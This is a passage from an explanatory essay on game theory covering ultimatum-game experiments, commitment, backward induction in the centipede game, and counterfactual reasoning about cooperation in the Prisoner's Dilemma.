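where α measures how much they mind being behind. Someone whose offer is $2 out of $10 would be $6 behind, so accepting is worth 2 − 6α. Rejecting is worth 0, since both then get nothing. Anyone with an α above one third would reject. For such a person rejection is a best response, so the threat is credible and subgame perfection is not violated. The prediction that people accept tiny offers came from assuming that they care only about their own money, which is the mistake Bonanno warns about in the case of Sarah and Steven.

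Unequal outcomes can't be the whole explanation, though. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2003) let proposers choose between only two splits of 10 points, one of which was always 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder. Responders' reactions to that split depended on what else the proposer could have chosen:

| Alternative to keeping 8 and offering 2 | Share of responders who rejected the offer of 2 |
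|---|---|
| Keep 5, offer 5 | 44% |
| Keep 2, offer 8 | 27% |
| No alternative | 18% |
| Keep 10, offer nothing | 9% |

The formula gives the same answer in all four rows because the payoffs from accepting and rejecting don't change from row to row. Responders evidently also cared about what the offer showed about the proposer. They compared what he did with what he could have done, as someone judging a threat would.

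The rival explanation is that responders learn to reject low offers in everyday life, where people deal with each other repeatedly and someone known to refuse bad offers will receive better ones. They may carry the habit into a laboratory where it no longer benefits them. In support of this, Fehr and Fischbacher reported in 2003 that most responders demanded more when later proposers could find out what they had accepted before. But the same result suggests that responders can tell a single encounter from a repeated one, and some still rejected low offers when their reputation wasn't at stake.

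Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues (2009) tested a version in which rejecting an offer cost the responder their share but left the proposer's untouched. Rejection doesn't punish the proposer and makes the outcome more unequal, so neither strategic reasoning nor a dislike of inequality would lead a responder to reject. Yet 30–40% of responders still rejected unfair offers, compared with 60–70% in the ordinary game. They suggested that anger acts as a commitment, an idea the economist Robert Frank had developed in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). People known to become angry at unfair treatment get better offers, but only if they can't turn the anger off when it harms them.

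On that account, the responder's immediate motive is a real dislike of unfair treatment, and people may have such feelings because being known to have them is an advantage. The experiments support the claim about motive better than the claim about its origin, because they observe what people do now and not how they came to do it. The motive also has limits. In a 2011 experiment in northeast India with very large sums, Steffen Andersen and colleagues found that rejection rates approached zero as the stakes increased.

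### When commitment backfires

A commitment that the opponent doesn't know about binds the agent without influencing the opponent. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if anyone attacks the country, and switches it on before announcing it. An American general, unaware of the machine, orders an attack.

Even a small chance that the opponent will misperceive a commitment can matter. Suppose the agent in the game of Up and Down has made an irrevocable choice, but her opponent receives only a report of it, which is right 99% of the time. If he is confident that she chose Down, he will treat a report of Up as an error and play Right anyway. She could then choose Up and get 3, so his confidence would be misplaced. The only equilibrium without randomising is Up and Left, where she gets 1. Kyle Bagwell used this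 kind of argument in 1995 to show that the slightest noise can destroy the advantage of moving first.

Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that such games also have mixed equilibria that preserve almost all of the advantage. In this one, she chooses Down 99% of the time. He plays Right after every report of Down and after about half the reports of Up, and she averages 1.99. He now can't be sure that a report of Up is an error, so he has a reason to pay attention to it. Imperfectly observed commitments can therefore still work, but Bagwell's argument shows that they do so only if the opponent takes reports of a breach seriously.

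The agent can also be mistaken about her opponent. Suppose she commits to the even mixture, believing that Right against Down is worth 1 to him, when it is really worth 0.9. Right then earns him 0.45 on average and Left earns him 0.5, so he plays Left. She gets 0.5, half of what she would have had without committing. She could have protected herself by committing to play Down 60% of the time. He would then have played Right as long as Right against Down was worth more than two thirds to him, and she would have earned 2.4 instead of the 2.5 she hoped for. An incumbent that signs a contract to fight takes a similar risk. If a rival enters because it hasn't understood the contract, the incumbent has to fight and earns 0, when without the contract it could have accommodated and earned 1.

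If both sides commit, both can end up worse off than if neither could commit. In the market with a price of 12 minus total output, each firm would like to be the leader and make 6 units. If both commit to that output before seeing the other's choice, they make 12 units in total, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. Without commitments, each would have earned 16. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve, but if both throw out their wheels at the same time, neither can swerve and they crash.

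Vincent Crawford (1982) used the same idea to explain why bargaining can break down even when both sides would gain from an agreement. Each bargainer tries to commit to a favourable demand without knowing whether the attempt will succeed. If only one succeeds, that bargainer gets the better deal. If both succeed and their demands are incompatible, they reach no deal. Each may still be right to try, since the chance of being the only one committed can outweigh the risk of deadlock.

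## What should players assume about moves that will not be made?

An incumbent firm's threat of a price war can matter even if the war never happens, whereas a farmer needs no plan for snow in July. In their textbook *Game Theory*, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole treat this as a key difference between games and individual decisions. In a decision problem, they write, events with probability zero are determined outside the problem and are irrelevant. In a game, what would happen if a player acted differently matters and is determined within the game.

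The philosopher Robert Stalnaker (1996), in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, replied that this contrast is an accident of how the two theories are formulated, not a difference in what they are about. A lone decision-maker also has to consider things she is certain won't happen, including the options she rejects. For example, a walker may be certain that she won't cross a frozen lake because of what would happen if she did. Decision theorists write such consequences into the problem at the start, whereas game theorists have to work them out from what the other players would do. Like Kadane and Larkey, Stalnaker treated an opponent's choice as one more uncertain event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes a passage in which he writes that games require no special concept of rationality.

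Unlike the ice, another player would form beliefs about why someone made an unexpected move. What happens next depends on those beliefs. Game theorists disagree about what the beliefs should be, and much of their argument concerns one game.

### The centipede game

Robert Rosenthal introduced the centipede game in 1981. Two players, Ann and Bob, take turns, and whoever's turn it is can either stop the game or pass. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, uses payoffs that give the following results when there are four moves:

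| How the game ends | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Bob stops at move 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Nobody stops | 6 | 5 |

*Backward induction* means working backwards from the last move, as in the chain-store game. At move 4, Bob gets 6 by stopping and 5 by passing, so he would stop. Ann can foresee this, so at move 3 she would stop and get 4 instead of 3. Bob can foresee that, so at move 2 he would stop and get 4 instead of 3. Ann should therefore stop at move 1 and take 2, since passing would get her only 1.

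The same reasoning applies however long the game is. With 100 moves, Ann stops at once and the players get 2 and 1, although they would have got 102 and 101 if both had always passed.

Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, show that in a six-move centipede, every equilibrium without randomising ends at the first move, even if we drop the requirement of subgame perfection and so allow empty threats. If the players' strategies led to a later stop, the player who moved just before it would gain by stopping at that move instead.

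### The paradox

Ann stops at move 1 because Bob would stop at move 2. He would stop there because Ann, being rational, would stop at move 3. But Bob would reach move 2 only if Ann had passed at move 1, which, according to the argument, no rational player does.

If Ann passes, Pacuit and Roy (2012), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, give two possible explanations: she made a mistake, or she doubts that Bob both is rational and expects her to choose rationally later. In either case, the players' rationality is no longer *common knowledge*, which would require that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

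Bob doesn't need much doubt about Ann's next move to change his mind. Stopping at move 2 gets him 4. If he passes, he gets 3 if Ann stops at move 3, but 6 if she passes again and he stops at move 4. If p is the probability that she would pass again, passing earns him 3 + 3p on average, which is more than 4 if p is above one third. At move 1, Ann gets 2 by stopping. If she passes and plans to stop at move 3, she gets 4 if Bob passes and 1 if he doesn't, so passing is better for her if the chance that he passes is above one third.

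So if Ann thinks that passing would make Bob doubtful enough, she has a reason to pass. Asheim and Brunnschweiler (2022), in *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, find the same thresholds of one third in a similar game with three moves. They describe the paradox as one in which a departure from backward induction may make a second worthwhile, and the prospect of the second may justify the first. However, if passing is a sensible way to create doubt, it is no longer evidence that Ann is irrational, so Bob has less reason to be doubtful.

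The problem also arises when two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma a known number of times. By backward induction, they should defect in every round, just as the chain store should accommodate in every town. Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden argued in 1989 that this conclusion is implausible, because a player might cooperate early on to signal a willingness to keep cooperating, and the partner might then cooperate in return for a while. Backward induction rules out that response only on the assumption that the partner would learn nothing from the signal.

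### Two theorems that seem to contradict each other

In 1995 Robert Aumann tried to settle what common knowledge of rationality implies. He called players *substantively rational* if they would choose rationally at every point where they might have to move, including points they know the game won't reach. He proved that if the players' substantive rationality is common knowledge at the start, they will follow backward induction. The theorem covers games in which players move one at a time and see all earlier moves, provided that tied payoffs never leave a player indifferent.

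In the model of knowledge behind this result, as Apt and Simon explain it, the analyst lists possible states, each of which specifies a complete strategy for every player. A player can't tell some of these states apart, and knows whatever is true in all the states that might be the real one. All players know their own strategies. A player is rational at a given point unless they know of another strategy that would earn them more from there on.

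In the centipede game, substantive rationality means that Bob would stop at move 4 in every state the players consider possible. Ann therefore knows he would, so she would stop at move 3. Bob knows she would, and the argument continues back to move 1. Each step of the proof uses what the players know before the game starts. Bob's plan for move 2 relies on his original knowledge that Ann would stop at move 3, as if he would learn nothing from her passing at move 1.

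Halpern recalls a round table at a 1998 conference where Aumann stated his theorem that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies backward induction, and Stalnaker then stated a theorem that it does not. *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* (Halpern, 2000) showed that both theorems are true. Aumann and Stalnaker agreed that a substantively rational player would choose rationally at any point if the game were to reach it, but they interpreted that "if" differently.

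### A game with three moves

Pacuit and Roy explain the difference with a small game. Ann moves first, then Bob, then Ann again, and each can stop or pass.

| How the game ends | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 3 |

This time backward induction leads to the best outcome for both players. Ann would pass at move 3, because 3 is better than 0. Bob would therefore pass at move 2, and Ann should pass at move 1.

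Now suppose that Ann's strategy is to stop at move 1 but to pass at move 3 if the game got that far. Bob's strategy is to stop at move 2. Both strategies are common knowledge. Ann stops, and both get 2. Her choice is rational, because if she passed, Bob would stop and she would get 1. Passing at move 3 would also be rational. It is less clear whether Bob's plan to stop at move 2 is rational.

On Aumann's interpretation, it isn't rational for Bob to stop at move 2, because he knows that Ann would pass at move 3 and that passing would therefore get him 3 instead of 1. The players are therefore not both substantively rational, and the example doesn't contradict Aumann's theorem.

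Under Stalnaker's interpretation, we imagine that Ann has actually passed at move 1. Bob was certain that she would stop, so he was wrong about her and may now doubt his other beliefs about her. In the example, he no longer rules out that she would stop at move 3 and leave him with 0. He doesn't know that passing would be better, so stopping is rational for him. It is common knowledge that everyone is substantively rational in this sense, yet Ann stops at move 1.

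On both interpretations, Ann plans to pass at move 3, so if Bob did pass, she would pass too and both would get 3. Bob's belief about her plan is different on Stalnaker's interpretation. He would have a reason to doubt that she would pass, though he would be mistaken.

Halpern's model represents this with a rule that picks, for any state and any point in the game, the closest state in which the game reaches that point. The rule must keep the players' strategies from that point on the same, but it can change what they know about each other. Halpern then adds the condition that, after a surprise, a player must not start to consider possible any later play they had ruled out. With this condition, common knowledge of substantive rationality does imply backward induction. The example violates the condition because Bob had ruled out Ann's stopping at move 3 but considers it possible after the surprise.

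Stalnaker also objected to the way such models represent knowledge. If players know only what is true in every state they can't distinguish from the real one, they can never be certain of something false. He pointed out that they therefore can't revise their beliefs. Such a model is hard to use to describe Bob's reaction to a surprise, since he could never have been wrongly certain that Ann would stop.

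The three-move game proves that backward induction can fail, but not that it is likely to. Bob counts as rational there as long as he doesn't *know* that passing is better. If he had to maximise his average payoff, he would stop only if he thought Ann was more than two-thirds likely to choose 0 over 3, and one odd move might not convince him of that.

### When only the moves actually made have to be rational

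Players are *materially rational* if they choose rationally at the points the game reaches. This assumption is easier to accept because it requires nothing of moves that nobody makes, but it is usually too weak to produce backward induction. In the three-move game, Bob never gets a turn, so he is materially rational whatever he plans to do. Ann stops at move 1 because he plans to stop at move 2, even though carrying out that plan would leave him 2 worse off. The incumbent's empty threat to fight a price war worked the same way.

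The centipede game is an exception. Aumann's 1998 paper proves that in this game, common knowledge of material rationality is enough to make Ann stop at once. Suppose that move 3 is the latest move the game could reach without violating this common knowledge. To get there, Bob must have passed at move 2, knowing that Ann would stop at move 3 and leave him with 3. He could have had 4 by stopping, so passing wasn't rational. The same argument rules out every move except the first, because a player who passes just before the other stops always loses 1.

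Aumann's proof reasons from the move before the last one reached, rather than from what would happen after the last one. That is enough in the centipede game because backward induction leads to the shortest possible game, so the proof only has to rule out longer ones. The same reasoning fails in the three-move game, where backward induction requires both players to keep passing, because if Ann stops at once, there is no earlier move at which someone could have done better.

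The proof also depends on judging players by what they know when they move. Suppose a centipede game has only the first three moves of the table, and Ann's passing at move 3 gives her 3 and Bob 6. Bob plans to pass at move 2. He thinks Ann's strategy is either to pass at move 1 and stop at move 3, or to stop at move 1 but pass at move 3 if the game got that far. Before the game, he doesn't know that his plan is bad, because it would earn him 6 against the second strategy if he got to move. But if he does get to move, he knows that Ann is using the first strategy and that passing will earn him 1 less than stopping. Aumann shows that his result would fail if players were judged only by what they knew before the game.

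The 1998 theorem doesn't assume that players would act rationally at points the game doesn't reach, and Aumann thought it avoided the dispute about how they "would" act if their turn came. But Ann's choice still depends on what Bob might do if she passed. If she knew that he would pass too, stopping for 2 would be irrational, because she would know that she could get 4 at move 3. The theorem shows that she can't pass while the players' rationality is common knowledge, but it doesn't show what Bob would believe if she did.

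### What does a surprising move reveal?

The economist Ken Binmore questioned backward induction in 1987, before Aumann proved either theorem. He objected that a rational player stays on the predicted path because of what would happen if she left it. If leaving it would be irrational, the other players would be foolish to ignore that evidence of her irrationality when they decide how to respond. In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, Binmore says it is now generally accepted that rational players wouldn't necessarily keep to their backward-induction strategies after someone had left the path.

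Aumann rejected the argument that backward induction undermines itself. His theorem assumes common knowledge of rationality. Ann's passing would show that this assumption was false, but the conclusion would still follow from it. He also described common knowledge of rationality as an ideal condition that people rarely meet in practice. So an adviser who accepted his theorem could still tell Ann to pass if she had any serious doubt about what Bob believed.

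In *Keep 'hoping' for rationality* (2009), Alexandru Baltag, Sonja Smets and Jonathan Zvesper proved that players who can revise their beliefs still follow backward induction if they are rational and it is common knowledge that everyone has a stable belief in everyone's rationality. A belief is *stable* if it would survive whatever happened in the game. On their account, whether a player is rational at some point in the game depends only on the choices that are still open, so Bob can learn that Ann acted irrationally at move 1 and still believe that she will act rationally at move 3.

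This attitude is reasonable after one slip but harder to justify after several. Suppose Bob thinks that a rational Ann would pass by mistake 1% of the time, independently on each turn, and that there is a one-in-a-million chance she is someone who always passes. After she has passed three times, the two explanations are about equally likely, since three slips in a row also have a probability of one in a million. After five passes, it is about 10,000 times more likely that she always passes. A stable belief in her rationality would require Bob to give that explanation no weight.

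Players can also treat a surprising move as part of a sensible plan and use it to predict later moves. This is called *forward induction*. Suppose Ann can take a sure 2, or give it up and play a game in which she and Bob each choose red or blue without seeing the other's choice. If both choose red, she gets 3 and he gets 1. If both choose blue, she gets 1 and he gets 3. If they choose differently, they get nothing. In one subgame-perfect equilibrium, Ann takes the 2 because she expects that they would both choose blue if she gave it up. But if she does give it up, Bob can infer that she hopes to get 3 and will choose red, so he should choose red as well. If Ann expects Bob to reason this way, she has a reason to give up the 2.

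Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi (2002) connected this kind of reasoning to *strong belief*, a belief that someone keeps until evidence contradicts it. If Ann passes at move 1 of the four-move centipede, Bob looks for an explanation consistent with her being rational. She may have expected him to pass at move 2, intending to stop at move 3 and take 4. In that case she was wrong about him but can still be expected to play rationally at move 3, so he should stop at once. According to Pacuit and Roy, the dominant view is that players reach the backward-induction result if they are rational and have common strong belief in rationality. Asheim and Brunnschweiler note that a related solution concept, also based on this kind of reasoning, always gives the same *outcome* as backward induction in games without relevant payoff ties.

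The players therefore reach that outcome if Bob sees Ann's pass as an isolated slip or as a rational plan based on a wrong guess about him. They may not reach it if he takes her pass as evidence that she will pass again.

Asheim and Brunnschweiler point out that this last inference requires Ann to move more than once. Suppose a third player, Carol, decides at move 3 and has the same payoffs as Ann. If Bob thinks he can learn nothing about Carol from Ann's behaviour, he will still expect Carol to stop, so he will stop at move 2 and Ann should stop at move 1. Asheim and Brunnschweiler's theory of rational play gives this result when each player moves only once, but allows other outcomes when a player moves more than once.

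Their theory requires players to treat information about one opponent as irrelevant to another. Stalnaker had argued that such assumptions seem justified in general only to someone who confuses causes with evidence. Ann's choice has no effect on Carol's, but Bob could still learn something about Carol from it. For example, if Ann passes because the organisers explained the rules badly, Carol may have misunderstood them too.

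### What people do

Experiments show how far real players are from stopping at once. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey (1992) had students play a centipede game in which the money doubled with every pass. In the four-move version, whoever stopped the game took most of the money, and those who had the chance to stop did so at these rates:

| Move | Payoff to the player who stops | Payoff to the other player | Share who stopped |
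|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first player) | $0.40 | $0.10 | 7% |
| 2 (second player) | $0.80 | $0.20 | 38% |
| 3 (first player) | $1.60 | $0.40 | 65% |
| 4 (second player) | $3.20 | $0.80 | 75% |

If nobody stopped, the first player got $6.40 and the second got $1.60. Across all versions of the experiment, only 37 of 662 games ended at the first move, and in 23 nobody stopped.

Stopping at once would have been a poor choice against these opponents. A first player who passed and planned to stop at move 3 would have got $1.60 about 62% of the time and $0.20 otherwise, an average of about $1.07, compared with $0.40 for stopping at once.

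Doubts about later moves can't explain why a player passes at the last move, because no moves follow it. Yet a quarter of the second players who reached it passed, giving up $1.60, which gave the other player $5.60 more. They may have been generous or confused. McKelvey and Palfrey explained the results by supposing that about 5% of players were altruists who always passed, and that the others sometimes made errors. The others would then have a reason to pass early on, much as an ordinary chain store has a reason to imitate a tough one.

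Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) tried the game with chess players, who are used to working out sequences of moves. At chess tournaments, 69% of first players stopped at once, including all the grandmasters. In a laboratory experiment, about 3% of games between students ended at the first move, compared with about 30% when students moved first against chess players. The students had not become better at reasoning backwards, but they apparently expected chess players to stop sooner, which gave them a reason to stop first.

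Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff (2011) got a very different result. Only about 4% of the chess players in their experiment stopped at the first move, and none of the grandmasters did. The same people also played Race to 100, in which two players take turns adding to a running total and whoever reaches 100 wins. In one version, they can add any number from 1 to 9 each turn. A player who brings the total to 90 is sure to win, because the other can then reach only 91 to 99. By the same reasoning, it is enough to reach 80, 70 and so on down to 10. Many players worked this out, but those who did well in the race were not systematically more likely to stop early in the centipede game.

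In Race to 100, a player who reaches 90 can win whatever the opponent does, so the game tests backward reasoning without requiring players to assume that their opponent is rational. In the centipede game, stopping at move 1 is the best choice only if the opponent is likely enough to stop at move 2. Someone who fully understands backward induction may therefore still pass at move 1. It is unclear why the two groups of chess players behaved so differently, but part of the reason could be that they expected different behaviour from their opponents.

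These results don't contradict Aumann's theorems, since the experimenters couldn't make the players' rationality common knowledge. They also provide little evidence about how people respond to a surprising pass, because in most of these games almost everyone passed at the first move, so their opponents had no reason to be surprised. A better test of Binmore's objection would use players who confidently expected the game to end at move 1 and, when it didn't, ask them what they expected to happen at move 3.

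## If I chose differently, would my opponent choose differently?

In the centipede game, Bob sees Ann pass and can draw conclusions from it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players choose at the same time, so neither can react to the other's choice. A player might still believe that her opponent would have chosen differently if she had. Whether it is reasonable for her to cooperate depends on whether that belief is reasonable.

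Bonanno, in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, considers a player who says that her opponent will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects. She therefore expects a payoff of 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she cooperates. Bonanno starts from the definition that a choice is rational if it is the best one given the person's preferences and beliefs. By that definition the player is rational, as were the followers of the radio preacher Harold Camping who sold their homes to publicise his prediction that God would take his chosen people up to heaven on 21 May 2011. Anyone who thinks the player is irrational has to find fault with her beliefs, because her conclusion follows from them.

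### When is a counterfactual true?

Her beliefs concern two choices, and she will make only one of them. Stalnaker (1968) and the philosopher David Lewis (1973) developed the best-known account of such counterfactual statements. On their account, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true if B holds in the worlds most similar to the actual world among those where A holds. "If I dropped this vase, it would break" is true if the vase breaks in the worlds most like ours where the speaker drops it. Stalnaker assumed that there is always one most similar world, while Lewis allowed several worlds to be equally similar.

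The account leaves open what counts as similar. Bonanno illustrates the problem with a web comic in which a father asks his son whether he would jump off a bridge if all his friends did. The son says he probably would, because it is more likely that the bridge is on fire than that all his level-headed friends went mad at once. His father was imagining an ordinary bridge and foolish friends.

Analysts face similar choices in games. Suppose a driver on a narrow road keeps left because she expects the oncoming driver to keep left. If she still expects this in the closest world where she keeps right, she is acting irrationally there. If she is still rational in that world, she must expect him to keep right. An analyst can hold fixed her beliefs or her rationality, but not both, and the general theory of counterfactuals doesn't determine which.

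A counterfactual can also be true without the player believing it, and her choice should be judged by what she believes would happen. In another of Bonanno's examples, Ann wants hot water and doesn't know that someone has swapped the labels on the taps. If she turned on the tap marked "cold", she would get hot water, but it is rational for her to turn on the one marked "hot". Similarly, a player's opponent might secretly be a computer that copies her choice. If she cooperated, her opponent would too, but she could still rationally defect if she believed that her opponent would defect whatever she did.

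### The independence condition

Standard game theory restricts these beliefs. A player must expect the same behaviour from her opponent whichever of her own options she is considering:

P(z | x) = P(z) for each of her actions x and each of his moves z.

Here P(z | x) is the probability she gives to his move z, supposing she does x. This *independence condition* allowed Brenda to use a single forecast of Charles's bid to compare all her own bids. Textbooks rarely state it. Bonanno quotes the philosopher William Harper, who called causal independence "part of the idealization built into the normal form" (the payoff table). The usual justification is that the opponent chooses without seeing her move, so her choice can't affect his.

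The condition is enough to rule out cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the opponent cooperates with probability q whatever the agent does, the agent earns 2q on average by cooperating and 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q by defecting, which is 1 more for every value of q.

Without the condition, she can have two forecasts. Let q₁ be the probability that he cooperates if she does, and q₂ the probability that he cooperates if she defects. Cooperating now earns 2q₁ and defecting earns 1 + 2q₂, so cooperating is at least as good if

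q₁ − q₂ ≥ 1/2.

Bonanno's player is certain that her opponent will match her, so for her the difference is 1. She could be much less confident and still do better by cooperating. If she expects her opponent to cooperate with probability 80% when she cooperates and 25% when she defects, cooperating earns 1.6 on average and defecting 1.5.

The familiar argument for defecting compares payoffs within each column of the table, where the opponent's action is the same. Those comparisons are undisputed, but they settle what the player should do only if she expects her opponent to act the same way whichever row she picks.

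### Rationality with beliefs held fixed

In 1987 Aumann proposed a definition of rationality for games with simultaneous moves, which Bonanno calls *Aumann-rationality*. By this definition, a player's choice is rational if no other choice would earn her more on average, given her beliefs about what the others are doing. The definition includes the independence condition without mentioning counterfactuals, because it uses her actual beliefs about the others to evaluate options she isn't taking. Hyun Song Shin remarked in 1992 that in work of this kind the assumptions about counterfactuals are "buried implicitly in the discussion". He stated them as an axiom, requiring that in the closest world where a player acts differently, she has the same beliefs about the others, and showed that the resulting definition is equivalent to Aumann's.

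Eduardo Zambrano (2004) instead judged a choice by the beliefs the player would have if she chose differently. In one of Bonanno's examples, a game of chicken, two drivers get 2 each if both swerve and 0 each if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. Suppose one driver goes straight, certain that her opponent will too. She is not Aumann-rational, since swerving would earn her 1 instead of 0. But suppose that in the closest world where she swerves, she expects him to swerve too. Given that expectation, going straight would earn her 4 and swerving 2, so Zambrano's definition counts going straight as rational. This is poor advice for someone certain of a crash, because it ignores her actual belief that her opponent will go straight.

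Oliver Board's 2006 definition uses a player's actual beliefs about what would happen if she chose differently. She is *causally rational* if she doesn't believe that another choice would earn her more. Board proved that causal rationality coincides with Aumann-rationality exactly when players believe in independence, meaning each believes the others would act the same whatever she did.

Bonanno shows how the two definitions can come apart with a model of four possible worlds:

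| World | Agent | Opponent | Closest world in which the agent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | World 4 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | World 3 |
| 3 | Defects | Defects | World 3 itself |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | World 4 itself |

The actual world is world 1, but the agent is certain that she is in world 2. She is right about what both players are doing, because they cooperate in both worlds. But she believes that if she defected, her opponent would defect too and she would get 1, as in world 3. In fact, he would still cooperate and she would get 3, as in world 4. She is causally rational because she expects 2 from cooperating and only 1 from defecting. She isn't Aumann-rational, because Aumann rationality is judged with her belief that he is cooperating held fixed, and defecting against a cooperator earns 3.

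Board's theorem therefore identifies the belief a player must have for cooperating to be irrational, but leaves open whether she should have it.

### When a change of mind might show

An opponent's choice might not be independent of a player's own, because the opponent might detect a change of strategy and respond to it. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2018) call players *translucent* if they think this might happen, whereas the players of standard game theory are *opaque*.

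In their main example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing earns a small reward r and being sued costs a large penalty p, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. But each firm must discuss its decision with its board, and news of the discussion may leak. Suppose a firm expects its rival not to sue, but thinks that if it decided to sue, the rival would hear of it and sue too with probability ε. Suing would then earn r − εp on average, and not suing earns 0. If the reward is $1 million and the penalty $50 million, any leak probability above 2% is enough to deter the firm from suing.

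With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used here, the probability has to be much higher. Suppose the agent expects her opponent to cooperate, but thinks he would detect a switch to defection with probability a and defect in return. Defecting earns her an average of 3(1 − a) + a = 3 − 2a. Cooperating earns 2, so it is at least as good once a reaches 1/2. Capraro and Halpern (2018), in *Translucent Players*, also allow for doubt about whether the opponent was going to cooperate. If the probability that he was is β, then q₁ is β and q₂ is (1 − a)β, so cooperating is at least as good when aβ ≥ 1/2. A player who thinks her opponent is 80% likely to cooperate needs a to be at least 0.625. If she thinks he is less than 50% likely to cooperate, no value of a is high enough.

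A leak is an ordinary cause, so these examples don't show that the independence condition is wrong for choices that stay secret. A defender of standard theory could say that the firms are playing a different game, with extra moves in which they learn of leaks and respond. Halpern and Pass considered modelling it this way but found it awkward, because each firm could change its mind after a leak, that change could leak too, and it would be unclear what it means for a firm to intend an action it may later revise. Instead, they keep the original table and let the closest world represent the point at which all these reactions end.

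Halpern and Pass's main theorem identifies which strategies translucent players could use. They assume that every player is rational, that every player believes the others would still be rational even if she switched strategies, that every player believes the others believe this, and so on. They call a strategy *minimax dominated* if its best payoff is lower than some other strategy's worst. No beliefs could justify such a strategy. Any other strategy makes sense to a player who believes that her opponent is making the best move for that strategy and would answer any switch with the worst move for her. They prove that the possible strategies are exactly those left after repeatedly deleting every minimax-dominated strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating can earn as much as 2 and defecting as little as 1, so both remain.

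If players instead believe that switching would leave the others' strategies and beliefs unchanged, the theorem gives the standard result, in which only defecting remains.

The requirement that others would stay rational limits which punishments a player can expect. Suppose two players each name a whole number from 1 to 10. Both receive the lower number, and if the numbers differ, whoever named the higher one gets an extra 0.5. Both might name 2 if each feared that naming a higher number would make her opponent switch to 1, leaving her with 1.5 instead of 2. But naming 1 always earns 1, and any other number earns at least 1.5, so a rational opponent would never name 1. Once the players rule out 1, naming 2 earns 2 and any higher number earns at least 2.5, so they can rule out 2 as well. The same argument eliminates every number except 10. Like subgame perfection, the requirement rules out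 empty threats.

Halpern and Pass also prove that, without this requirement, any pair of strategies is possible if it gives both players at least what they could guarantee for themselves. This result assumes that players are rational, know each other's strategies and commonly believe in each other's actual rationality. Both players can therefore name 2, because each can guarantee only 1.5. In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player can guarantee 1 by defecting, so they might both cooperate or both defect, but one can't cooperate while the other defects.

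### Is similarity a reason to cooperate?

Other arguments for cooperating rely on the players' similarity rather than on leaks. Two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma face the same payoffs, and if they are equally rational, it seems whatever reasoning convinces one should convince the other. They will then either both cooperate or both defect, and of these two outcomes, both prefer mutual cooperation. Bonanno attributes appeals to the game's symmetry to Steven Brams (1975) and Lawrence Davis (1977, 1985). Others reach the same conclusion by supposing the players are alike in some special way, such as being identical twins.

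Critics reply that the argument confuses what will happen with what could happen. Even if the agent is sure that she and her twin will act alike, he chooses separately, and her switching to defection wouldn't change his choice. Two clocks from the same factory may always show the same time, but turning back the hands of one doesn't affect the other. On this view, she should consider every outcome that her choice could cause, including those she is certain won't occur.

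Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, agree that one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, but argue that it would be fallacious to conclude that a rational player must treat the two as independent. In physics, measurements on two entangled particles can match even though neither causes the other. Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green (1999) had used the same comparison to suggest that two players' choices could be causally independent but certain to match, though Bonanno notes that this interpretation may be controversial. The comparison is imperfect because a physicist can't choose the result of her measurement, but a player chooses her action.

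The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn built a theory of equilibrium on correlations of this kind. In a *dependency equilibrium*, each player has a separate forecast of the other's action for each of her own actions, and chooses the best action given those forecasts. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one such equilibrium. Spohn insists that the players needn't believe their actions affect each other, only that a common cause in the past influenced both.

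Game theorists already allow a third player to believe that two other players' choices have a common cause. Aumann (1987) gave the example of two players who may have attended the same business school. A third player who doesn't know what the school teaches can expect them to act alike, even though they choose independently. Bonanno asks why a player shouldn't be allowed to reason in the same way about herself and her opponent. He concludes that the cooperator's beliefs may be far-fetched but are not necessarily irrational.

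Suppose the school teaches all its students to cooperate or teaches them all to defect. An outsider who sees one graduate cooperate learns what the school taught, and so what the other graduate is likely to do. The graduate already knows what it taught. If it taught cooperation, she expects her old classmate to cooperate whatever she does, so she would gain by defecting. A common cause gives her a reason to cooperate only if she can still learn something about her opponent from her own choice after accounting for everything she already knows about herself. This is more plausible if the two share a way of reasoning and she hasn't yet worked out what it will lead her to choose.

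The likeness also has to be fairly strong. Suppose she thinks there is a probability s that his choice is bound to match hers, and that otherwise it is unrelated. Then q₁ and q₂ differ by s, so she needs s to be at least 1/2. Even then, causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about whether she should act on a correlation that she knows isn't causal.

### Can a player predict her own choice?

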